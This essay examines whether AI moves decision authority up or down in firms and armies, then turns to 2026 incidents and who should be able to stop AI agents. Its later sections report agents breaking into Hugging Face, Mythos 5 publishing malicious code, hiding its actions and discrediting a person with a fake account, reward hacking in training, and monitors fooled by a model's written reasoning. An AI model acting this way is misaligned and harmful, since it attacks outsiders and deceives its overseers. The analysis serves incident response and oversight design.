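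Artillery batteries that share ammunition and targets probably have a high λ and a low α, while a special forces team far behind enemy lines has the reverse. AI might therefore centralize decisions about artillery long before it centralizes decisions about patrols. The model fits armies only loosely, because lieutenants do not own their platoons or bargain over the proceeds, and because it leaves out the delays and misjudgments that have caused most of the trouble with live feeds.

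Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also consider a headquarters that can process information about only K of its N cafés. Central control is then better if:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

With ten cafés and α at 0.2, if headquarters can process only two cafés, central control is worthwhile when λ, the gain from coordination, is above 6.2. That threshold falls to about 2.5 if headquarters can process five cafés and to 1.24 if it can process all ten. If AI raises K, the number of cafés headquarters can process, central control becomes worthwhile for much smaller gains from coordination.

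### Cookies, supermarkets and combat

Some companies centralized decisions this way long before modern AI. In the 1980s, headquarters at Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to decide when each store should mix dough, which varieties it should bake and when it should hand out free samples. Debbi Fields, the company's co-founder, said that "the manager's responsibility is to execute the plan – not to plan". Walmart began linking its stores to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers came to decide what each store would stock. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that the four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 percent in the 1970s to over 40 percent, and that companies investing heavily in information technology tend to grow larger.

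Market shares show which companies grew, but not who makes the decisions inside them. Mrs. Fields and Walmart are better evidence, but they are two companies well known for centralizing. Bloom and colleagues' survey of manufacturers, by contrast, linked shared company records to more autonomy for plant managers. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI centralize their decisions. A cookie store is also easy to plan for from a distance, since it sells much the same things every day and nobody is trying to make the forecast fail.

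Brynjolfsson and Hitzig name several conditions that would favor local control even with very capable AI. A person on the spot has an advantage when a decision depends on something only he can perceive, such as a stranger's expression, or when the situation is so rare that there is little data about it. Slow or unreliable communications also favor local decisions, which is why rovers on Mars have to act on their own. Laws may require a human decision, and local managers may react better in turbulent times. Combat meets nearly all of these conditions. They expect the exceptions to shrink as AI and communications improve, but an enemy has strong reason to keep communications unreliable by jamming radios.

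### Headquarters' knowledge can travel too

In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a comment on Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's paper, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters holds much of the unspoken knowledge in a franchise, such as knowledge of marketing and supply chains, while many local decisions follow a written manual. AI could give a restaurant owner the demand forecasts and stock planning that only a large company could once afford, so the owner might need headquarters less. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals using AI did as well in an innovation challenge as teams working without it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that AI could spread knowledge outward in this way, but they think large gains from coordination would still favor centralization.

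An army resembles Goldfarb's franchise in that its manuals already tell a platoon leader how to clear a building, while officers learn to plan a division's supplies largely through years of staff work. But Goldfarb also relies on AI spreading quickly to ordinary people, as it has among American adults. A lieutenant can't subscribe to a classified system, so his superiors decide whether he gets one and what it lets him see.

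One military argument for moving decisions down is that AI can give a company the analysis it would otherwise request from its battalion. In *The U.S. Army, Artificial Intelligence, and Mission Command*, Jensen and Kwon (2025) imagine an infantry company in 2028. Its commander uses drone and satellite data and terrain predictions to find the ground that will protect the company's flank, and he sends a platoon there. Software compares the terrain, the company's readiness and past battles, and suggests where to engage the enemy. The platoon leaders refine these suggestions and give their own orders. Jensen, a scholar and reserve officer, and Kwon, an Army general, think this will work only if soldiers learn how such systems reach their recommendations, and they complain that the Army offers few tactical exercises that use AI.

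In *Mission Command's Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, Matei and Reed (2025) are more worried that junior leaders will receive too much information. They propose that AI organize reports and video from the field, then give each leader only what he needs. Instead of 40 updates about collapsed bridges, a battalion commander would get one message that his main supply route is blocked, with a recommended alternative. In their fictional example, a Ukrainian captain sees a single alert about a halted armored column and requests a strike, while analysts at headquarters study the whole battlefield.

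This design would save the captain time, but it does not clearly move decisions down. Headquarters would see everything while the captain saw only a selection, so headquarters would keep the wider view that Lamb considers a good reason to overrule a subordinate. Units would also lack the shared picture that Cebrowski and Garstka expected would let them coordinate without orders. Matei and Reed acknowledge that so much visibility could tempt senior leaders to "hover over every tactical decision". They want careful design to prevent this, but they do not explain how it would stop a general who wanted to do so.

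AI may also shrink headquarters. In American University's *AI is About to Radically Alter Military Command Structures*, Jensen argues that military staffs have grown so large that they coordinate slowly and are easy to find and bomb, as happened to Russian command posts in Ukraine. AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, could draft plans and update estimates with fewer people. His team at the Center for Strategic and International Studies compared designs for such a staff in three scenarios of a war over Taiwan: a blockade, missile strikes and an invasion. The design in which people and agents continuously revised the plan together performed best in all three. The team tested the designs with AI models, so the result does not show how tired officers would perform.

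With a smaller staff, fewer people would send questions to units in the field, which could have spared Hagenbeck some telephone calls during Operation Anaconda. But if AI lets each remaining officer follow more units, a small headquarters could interfere as much as a large one. Jensen's proposal would make headquarters faster and harder to hit, but it does not specify which decisions headquarters should make.

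*Cognitive Warfare and Organizational Design* (Silver, Sick and colleagues, 2026) argues that armed forces will get more from AI if they let people at lower levels act on it, because a centralized force may use it only to advise. The paper cites a study of management consultants in which trained people who had performed below average improved by 43 percent with AI, compared with 17 percent for those above average. If the same were true of officers, AI would narrow the gap between an inexperienced lieutenant and his colonel, giving the colonel less reason to step in. But consultants work at desks and have time to reread an answer. The study also found that untrained users did worse when they used AI for tasks beyond its abilities.

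Some writers expect an army's habits to determine whether AI moves command decisions up or down. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process*, an article in *The Defence Horizon Journal*, argues that AI makes both close central control and fast local decisions possible, and that Western armies are well placed to use it for local decisions because they have long practiced delegation. Yet a tradition of delegation may not prevent centralization. France has one, but the article quotes the French Army's complaint that centralizing digital tools can "slow down, paralyse, or discourage subordinate initiative". Germany also had one, and it did little to restrain Hitler's central control of military decisions.

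### Officers using AI in exercises

*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two exercises from July 2025 in which the US Army War College watched officers plan with an AI system called Donovan. Scale AI built the system, which ran OpenAI's GPT-4o model.

In the first, on 1 July, Army strategists on a basic course had to propose an American response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than Donovan's first recommendation, so they did not simply accept its advice. But neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which was not in the scenario. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such models cannot, by design, raise an unforeseen consideration. One omission is too little evidence for that. The students missed Taiwan too, and the exercise's leader said student proposals had been leaving it out since it became less prominent in the news. GPT-4o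 was also already old, and later models are far more capable.

The second exercise, on 18 July, was a Pacific war game for officers on a theater army staff course. The organizers discouraged one team from using Donovan at the start because of problems in earlier experiments. As soon as the rules allowed, the team asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources, and the team took 30 minutes to notice. Even then, one member defended it by saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf report that the team nearly lost the game because of the delay.

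They call their evidence anecdotal and do not report how long a team would have taken to find the same flaw in a colleague's plan. The team's deference is still worrying because a better model might not fix it, since people have less reason to check a system that is nearly always right. If lieutenants defer in the same way, giving them AI could leave them with the authority to make decisions but little practice in making them. Adam Ropelewski argues in Modern War Institute's *Innovation and Autonomy in Future War* (2026) that AI can improve shared understanding but that relying on it too much could weaken junior leaders' initiative.

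### Decisions that nobody reassigned

In June 2026 the US Department of War announced Agent Network, a system of AI agents that would continuously search intelligence and operational data and present commanders with options. In August, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) argued in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that such agents change who decides what, "often without an explicit organizational decision to do so". They think agents shift all three of Alberts and Hayes's dimensions at once.

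In one of their scenarios, an agent maintains a shared map of everything near a group of warships. The agent decides for itself where the map has gaps and which radar, aircraft, sonar or ally to consult to fill them. Suppose it keeps consulting aircraft to the north and neglects the sonar to the south. The admiral may see an empty sea to the south on the map and send his ships there. He still has the authority to decide, but the agent's choice of sources has limited what he can conclude. He or his staff used to decide where to look, and the agent now does so without anyone having chosen to delegate that decision.

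Staff officers have always influenced commanders in this way, by choosing which reports to show them. In both cases, the admiral keeps what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, while the officer or the agent gains part of the real authority. But the admiral knows that he has an intelligence officer, can ask what she left out and can replace her if she misleads him. He may not know that anyone needs to ask what an agent left out. Richard and colleagues add that the agent carries its own inferences over from one watch to the next, and the officer who takes over can't tell those inferences from sensor detections.

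A second scenario shows how loosely worded authority can cause trouble. An agent that manages units across a theater of war proposes moving a maintenance unit from one support area to another. It also proposes moving the unit screening the main attack, an hour before the attack begins. A rule that lets the agent reassign units would cover both moves, although no commander would treat them alike. Richard and colleagues suggest software that blocks specified kinds of action until an officer authorizes them. Someone would have to decide in advance which decisions to reserve for officers, as with the lists that could tell junior leaders what to refer upward.

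If an agent makes proposals faster than an officer can study them, the officer may come to approve nearly all of them, leaving the agent effectively making the decisions. A high approval rate alone would not show this, because an officer would also approve nearly everything from an excellent system. Richard and colleagues therefore recommend recording which proposals officers reject and why.

Their argument is plausible but untested. They reviewed 240 published methods for testing military AI and interviewed a dozen experts, but they mostly inferred the problems from how AI agents work, and their scenarios are invented.

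An AI agent has no place in the chain of command, so decisions that rely on one do not simply move up or down. Much depends on who sets the agent's priorities. If headquarters decides which sources the agent should prefer, it can shape a lieutenant's choices without watching him or sending him orders, much as Mrs. Fields did with its stores. A lieutenant who can change those settings, or at least see which sources the agent skipped, keeps more control over the decision.

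### Producing plans and judging them

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's prediction depends heavily on K, the number of units that headquarters can process. Their model makes no distinction between processing by people and by machines, but the difference matters a great deal in an army that requires an officer's approval. Suppose AI can digest reports from ten companies, but the colonel has time to judge decisions for only two. For decisions that need his approval, K is still two, and with α at 0.2, central control needs a coordination gain above 6.2, instead of 1.24 if K were ten. The argument that AI will centralize command is therefore much stronger if AI lets the leader judge more decisions than if it only gives him more to judge.

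AI can produce more options than an officer has time to review. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that in a 2025 experiment called DASH 2, software from each of two companies produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 battle-management problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need 100 hours. In practice, the officer would look at a few that the software or staff had ranked highest, so the software or staff would already have made most of the choice. The Air Force rated the software's accuracy as equal to people's, but Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can* cites an American general who said that some of its plans would not have worked.

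The next experiment, DASH 3, produced better plans. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* reports that AI systems took less than a minute to generate a plan that accounted for risk, fuel, timing and routes, and that 97 percent of the best system's plans were workable. People typically took about 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their plans were workable. Comparing the best system with typical human performance favors the software somewhat, but the gap is large. The officer in charge told the Air Force that his team saw no invented facts, which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasts with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

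If AI could reliably produce workable plans, an officer would spend less time checking details such as whether the aircraft had enough fuel. He would still have to judge whether the attack was worth making, because a workable plan can serve the wrong purpose. That judgment may depend on something a general knows, such as a ceasefire due that evening, or on something a captain knows, such as which house is full of refugees. AI could pass either fact to the other person, but only if someone has recorded it.

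In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) expects commanders to spend less time assembling information and more time judging what it means, which would let them make more decisions. For example, a commander who needs ten minutes for each decision, seven of them to find out the facts, can make six decisions an hour. If AI supplied the facts at once, he could make 20. But if the same system raised the number of problems reaching him from five an hour to 25, he would go from keeping up to falling five further behind every hour. Pfaff argues that the advantage will go more to systems that help people understand a situation than to those that process more information.

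The military tests so far have mostly measured speed. Matei and Reed cite a simulation by West Point students in which AI cut the time between detecting a target and firing from 11.0 minutes to 7.7, but this result does not show whether the students fired at the right targets. In the War College game, Donovan could produce a plan almost at once, but a team of officers took half an hour to see what was wrong with it.

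A more useful experiment would give battalion commanders and platoon leaders the same mix of sound and flawed AI plans, then increase the number they had to review each hour. Researchers could record how many and what kinds of flaws each group caught. If commanders kept catching flaws as the number of plans rose, AI would have made central control more practical. If platoon leaders caught flaws that commanders missed because they knew the ground, the Army would have good reason to leave those decisions with them.

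## Dashboards and authority in an AI emergency

On Saturday, 27 June 2026, a cybersecurity monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. On-call staff traced it to a test in which AI agents were using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the staff decided the test did not need to stop. About two weeks later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data.

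The people closest to events made the June decision, as decentralized command recommends, and it turned out badly. That gives OpenAI's leaders an obvious reason to want the next such alert on their own screens. But they can look into only a few alerts themselves, and they might have made the same mistake in June.

### From stopping an agent to warning the public

An AI emergency may require someone to stop an agent, halt a training run, withdraw a model or warn outsiders. An engineer can stop an agent by ending a program, and can usually restart it. Halting a training run wastes expensive computing time, but the company can resume from a saved copy. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company threw away three days of training in February 2026 on its Mythos Preview model, which was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks. Withdrawing a model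 cuts off everyone who relies on it. A warning is the hardest of these steps to undo, because outsiders have already heard it.

The companies' safety frameworks reserve the largest decisions for senior people. Under OpenAI's framework of April 2025, an internal group gives advice, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and a board committee can reverse the decision. In 2025, Anthropic's policy relied on the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer". Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 leaves approval to its governance bodies. These procedures suit planned decisions, such as whether to release a model. If a test goes wrong on a Saturday night, the person who can stop it is more likely to be whoever is on duty.

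Reporting laws set deadlines in days. California's law on the most capable models, in force since January 2026, gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Loss of control of a model counts only if someone dies or is hurt, so the attack on Hugging Face would not have qualified on that ground. *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (Governor of California, 2026) proposes widening the definition to cover such attacks, and says that no federal law requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents.

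The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed sets the deadlines: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for other harms. In both California and Europe, the time runs from when the developer finds out, so an unnoticed incident has no deadline. The rules cover reporting to the authorities and leave each company to decide who may stop an agent.

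Some American politicians want officials to have that power. Governor Gavin Newsom's order asked experts to advise within two months on requiring an emergency shutoff, or "kill switch". *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) traces the idea to a bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Other proposals would let government officials order a shutdown themselves, which would move the decision from the company to the government.

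An official with this authority would still depend on people lower down. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji point out in *AI Kill Switches* that the organization with technical control of a shutdown may not be the AI's developer. Before giving an order, the official would have to learn where the incident was coming from, choose the least disruptive way to stop it, and find out whom to call. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the official would have formal authority, but much of the real authority would stay with the engineers who could answer those questions.

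### Who noticed and who stopped the tests

The attack on Hugging Face apparently ran from Saturday 11 July to Monday 13 July, according to a Reuters report relayed by Smith in *OpenAI Agent Hacked Hugging Face—and Went Unnoticed for Days*. OpenAI told Reuters that the report contained inaccuracies but did not identify them. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents took tens of thousands of automated actions, and Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. Spread evenly over three full days, 17,000 events would be about four a minute. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, an organization that tests AI models, describes the agents coordinating the attack on an unapproved shared message board.

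Hugging Face's monitoring detected the intrusion. OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible only after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. Willison (2026), who built a timeline from OpenAI's conference talk, writes that Hugging Face had already disabled the credentials because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face had therefore acted before OpenAI knew whom its agents had attacked.

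OpenAI's announcement on 21 July prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company began the review and stopped all its cybersecurity tests on Thursday, 23 July. By Friday it had found three incidents, the earliest from April, in which its Claude models had entered real organizations' systems. It notified the three organizations on Monday, and the two it could reach had not noticed the incidents.

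In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a setup error had left the machines online. A model called Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of code, and 15 real systems installed it. PyPI's automatic security removed the package after about an hour. The removal didn't require approval from Anthropic, where nobody knew that the package existed.

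The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, detected its own incident much sooner. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that AISI ran 122 times with internet access deliberately enabled. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The team running the test began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. It found that Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub, a site where programmers share software. AISI ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

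That hour came late in the incident, since the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5. While the agent was still running, an outsider, whom SC Media names as Sinan Can Demir, had caught the malicious code and warned the project's maintainer. The agent then tried to hide what it had done and used a fake account to discredit Demir.

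AISI credits its security team with the alert and its evaluation team with the review. But neither its announcement nor Anthropic's states who gave the order to stop, whether that person needed approval, or how long any approval took. Those facts would help show whether an organization lets lower-level staff decide or only reports upward quickly. A one-hour response could come from a duty engineer who acted immediately or from a director who happened to be available.

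Tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an invented emergency, could provide some of the missing information. Anthropic promised in its 2025 policy to hold exercises for emergencies such as having to restrict a model already in use. Organizers would need to log who made each decision, whom they consulted first and how long it took. However, players would risk little blame, so an exercise would probably make people look readier to act than they would be in a real emergency.

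### Why leaders might take the decisions over

An AI company's leaders have strong reasons to watch a dashboard and act on what they see. One bad decision could harm many people or end the company, and the chief executive would have to answer for it. Because there are few people at the top, serious-looking alerts from any team may reach the same two or three executives. Singer's four-star general took charge of an air strike for similar reasons. Singer's example is only an analogy, because it involves an officer with decades of combat training and a weapon that did nothing until he gave the order.

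It is plausible that executives would take decisions away from duty staff in an AI emergency, but the evidence comes mostly from how generals have behaved. The evidence from outside the armed forces is a laboratory game in which bosses kept decisions even when delegating would have paid them more, and its players were not running AI companies. The published accounts of the 2026 incidents contain no clear case of an executive taking a decision away from duty staff.

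Central decision-making suits AI companies better than armies in one respect, because much of what an AI agent does is already text. A lieutenant knows things that no camera records, such as the mood of a village. An executive at an AI company can read the same log of commands as the engineer on duty, including the reasoning that the model writes out as it works. The engineer's advantage comes mainly from knowing what the test should look like when nothing is wrong. That is easier to write down than a village's mood, though a busy executive may still not have time to read it.

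An engineer may also refer the decision to an executive to avoid blame. Ending an expensive test over a false alarm would be embarrassing, and letting an attack continue would be worse. Tennis officials leaned toward the less troublesome error when their calls were subject to review, which suggests that such worries affect decisions, but they could not refer a call to anyone. Testing this at AI companies would require the companies' own records, which could show, for example, whether engineers asked permission more often after executives gained access to the alerts.

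### What the dashboard would miss

In the worst cases of 2026, nobody knew about the problem, so leaders had no decision to take over. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, after finding a fourth incident, from January, that its first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. The new search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that software flagged, which would have taken one person about 175 years at six an hour, day and night.

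A dashboard can also give false reassurance. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after the fact, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident. The model had argued so persistently that it was in a simulation that the monitors accepted the claim too. Franks misread a correct map, whereas these monitors would have reported the agent's mistaken account as their own verdict.

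Asking the agent might not help much. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's incident in a simulation. They paused Mythos 5 as it was about to submit the malicious code, then edited the summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the project's maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. When they asked it directly after about four such edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would do harm and was out of bounds. When they let it resume the task instead, it continued the attack in every sample they observed, even after 16 edits.

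Järviniemi and colleagues then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the summary, and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples. An instruction from the user might have worked better. Even so, the comparison with a lieutenant fails here, because a lieutenant normally obeys an order to cease fire. Engineers should not rely on a message to stop an agent that is pursuing a task. They need a way to stop it that works without its cooperation, such as cutting its access to the tools it uses.

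Speed is another reason to doubt that executives would end up making these decisions. An agent generating four events a minute would get through 40 during a ten-minute call. Companies have responded mainly with automatic limits. Anthropic now runs a classifier, a program that looks for attempts to escape a test or reach the internet unexpectedly. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's checks, its new live monitors reliably caught the behavior seen in the incidents. OpenAI concluded that the guardrails on its public products would have detected the Hugging Face attack as unsafe. In October, AISI (2026) argued that test environments must prevent harm even when the models in them behave unexpectedly.

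Even with automatic limits, leaders must decide in advance what the classifier blocks, which tests may run without it, and how many false alarms the company will tolerate. OpenAI had deliberately reduced its models' safeguards for the test that led to the attack. A chief executive may affect the outcome more by approving such settings than by watching the alerts.

### Ten alerts an hour

Suppose a leader receives ten alerts an hour and needs ten minutes on average to judge each one. The leader can handle six an hour, so the backlog grows by four an hour. After three hours, 12 alerts are waiting, and the next to arrive will wait about two hours before the leader looks at it.

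AI-written summaries might double the leader's speed to 12 alerts an hour. With 10 alerts arriving each hour, the average time from arrival to decision would then be 1/(12 − 10) hours, or 30 minutes, by the formula for waiting lines. If duty staff settled 80 percent of the alerts instead, only two an hour would reach the leader. Those would take an average of 1/(6 − 2) hours, or 15 minutes, with the leader working at six an hour without summaries.

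| Arrangement | Alerts reaching the leader per hour | Alerts the leader can judge per hour | Average time to the leader's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader judges every alert | 10 | 6 | Backlog grows by 4 an hour |
| Summaries double the leader's speed | 10 | 12 | 30 minutes |
| Duty staff settle 80% | 2 | 6 | 15 minutes |
| Duty staff settle 80%, plus summaries | 2 | 12 | 6 minutes |
| Duty staff settle 80%, and the rest take 20 minutes each | 2 | 3 | 60 minutes |

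The third row may be too optimistic, because duty staff would settle the easy alerts and send up the hard ones, which take longer to judge. In the last row, each hard alert takes the leader 20 minutes. The average time to a decision is then an hour, and the leader is busy two thirds of the time with only two alerts an hour. Delegating would still help, because the other eight alerts would no longer wait for the leader. Summaries would bring the average for the hard alerts back to 15 minutes, if they left out nothing important.

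The duty staff also need time for their share. Eight alerts an hour, at ten minutes each, would take 80 minutes of work, so one person could not keep up and two would be fairly busy. They would make mistakes of their own, as OpenAI's staff seem to have done in June.

Anthropic has faced a similar overload outside an emergency. By spring 2026 it was producing training environments, the artificial tasks on which a model practices, faster than its systems could vet them. A person had to judge each environment that the software flagged, and some reviewers wrongly dismissed flags as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Anthropic does not attribute these mistakes to haste, but they show that having a person review every flag does not guarantee careful decisions.

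Even a 15-minute wait for the leader's decision is too long if the agent keeps working. At the pace of the Hugging Face attack, the agent would produce about 60 more recorded events in that time. The wait matters much less if the agent has already stopped and the leader only has to decide whether it may continue.

### Low authority to stop, high authority to restart

One design would let any duty engineer, or an automatic monitor, stop an agent at once without asking permission, but only a senior person could approve a restart. The engineer would freeze the agent where possible, keeping its files and logs for investigators, and report the stop afterwards. A slow reply from the senior person would then waste computing time but would not let an attack continue.

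An engineer needs only a reasonable suspicion to stop an agent, but before it is restarted, someone has to know what went wrong, whether other tests have the same flaw and what another failure would do to outsiders. A senior leader is better placed to bring those answers together, which meets Lamb's condition that a superior should have a wider view. The team running the test also wants its results, so it should not be the only judge of whether to resume.

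AISI's response came close to this pattern. It ended the runs within an hour, but most of its testing did not resume until about 1 October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). In the two months before then, several teams tightened internet access and added live monitoring, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. Anthropic has also restarted work in stages. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and required each environment it fixed to pass a new review. After the July incidents it paused its riskier environments for several weeks, and some stayed paused after most training had resumed.

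These cases show that organizations can stop quickly and restart slowly, but not that this design works better than the alternatives. Neither organization compared it with another design, and the rank of the people who approved each step is unclear. The argument for separating the decision to stop from the decision to restart depends on reasoning about time and knowledge, and the analogy with Lamb's generals adds little to it.

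The design could also create a new backlog. If a monitor stopped ten agents an hour and the only executive who could restart them handled six an hour, stopped agents would pile up just as alerts had. The executive might then approve restarts without reading the evidence. Engineers might hesitate to stop anything, knowing how long a restart takes.

A simple rule shows how large this second effect could be. An engineer should stop the agent if p × H is larger than C, where p is the chance that an alert is real, H is the harm that stopping would prevent and C is the cost of stopping. If a real break-in would do $5 million of damage and a short interruption costs $10,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of a real break-in is above 0.2 percent. If a slow restart raised the cost to $500,000, the threshold would rise to 10 percent, and a sensible engineer would let many doubtful alerts pass.

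Duty staff should therefore be able to clear obvious false alarms under written criteria and refer only serious stops to their superiors. An engineer from another team could check each quick restart. The company should treat a mistaken stop as a normal part of testing. If it punishes the first engineer who interrupts an important run unnecessarily, the others will start asking permission before stopping one.

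An agent may sometimes need a way to stop. In the January incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. In another incident, an internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its target as real. The model usually continued in Anthropic's later reruns, which suggests that the outcome was partly luck. A stop button for agents is easy to add and worth having, but people still need one that they control.

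### When stopping does harm

Withdrawing a model that hospitals or security teams use could hurt many people at once, whereas ending a test rarely hurts anyone outside the company. If withdrawal cost users $2 million and a real problem would cause $5 million in harm, withdrawal would be worthwhile only if the chance of a real problem were above 40 percent. A duty engineer who can see the alert but not how customers use the model is poorly placed to estimate either amount. The engineer's limited view is a better reason to involve a senior leader than the leader's wish to see everything.

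An automatic limit on a model can hurt defenders. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators asked Claude models to analyze the logs of the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish defenders from attackers. The investigators used a Chinese model on their own computers instead. A company that withdrew its best model during an emergency might similarly hinder everyone who was using it to respond.

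Stopping an agent can also come too late or leave part of the problem behind. Ending the Mythos 5 run would not have removed its package from the 15 systems that had installed it. In AISI's test, one agent left public messages with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them, which an engineer who stopped only the first agent would have missed. Stopping an agent halfway through repairing a database could leave the database broken, although a well-designed system would let engineers undo the unfinished work.

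Narrower steps avoid some of these problems. Duty staff could have standing permission to block one account or tool, while a senior leader would normally decide whether to withdraw the whole model. If nobody senior replied within, say, ten minutes, the duty officer could withdraw it alone. This resembles command by negation, a US Navy practice in which subordinates say what they intend to do, then do it unless the commander objects. The evidence for this practice comes from naval warfare, and an AI company would have to rehearse it, including what to do if the leader replies just before the deadline and asks for more time.

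Public and private warnings need different approval rules. A false public warning could cause alarm, and even an accurate one could expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it, so there is good reason to require senior leaders' approval. A private call to an organization whose systems an agent may have entered carries much less risk, and each day of delay leaves the organization exposed. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and notified the victims on Monday. It has not explained what happened over the weekend. A security engineer with the authority to notify victims could have called them then.

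Companies also influence what outsiders learn later. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and it has since promised outside evaluators wider access. But when a company can decide whether a warning appears, people at every level have a conflict of interest, from the engineer whose test went wrong to the chief executive. Moving the decision up or down inside the company does not remove that conflict, which is the best argument for a legal duty to tell the victims within a short deadline.
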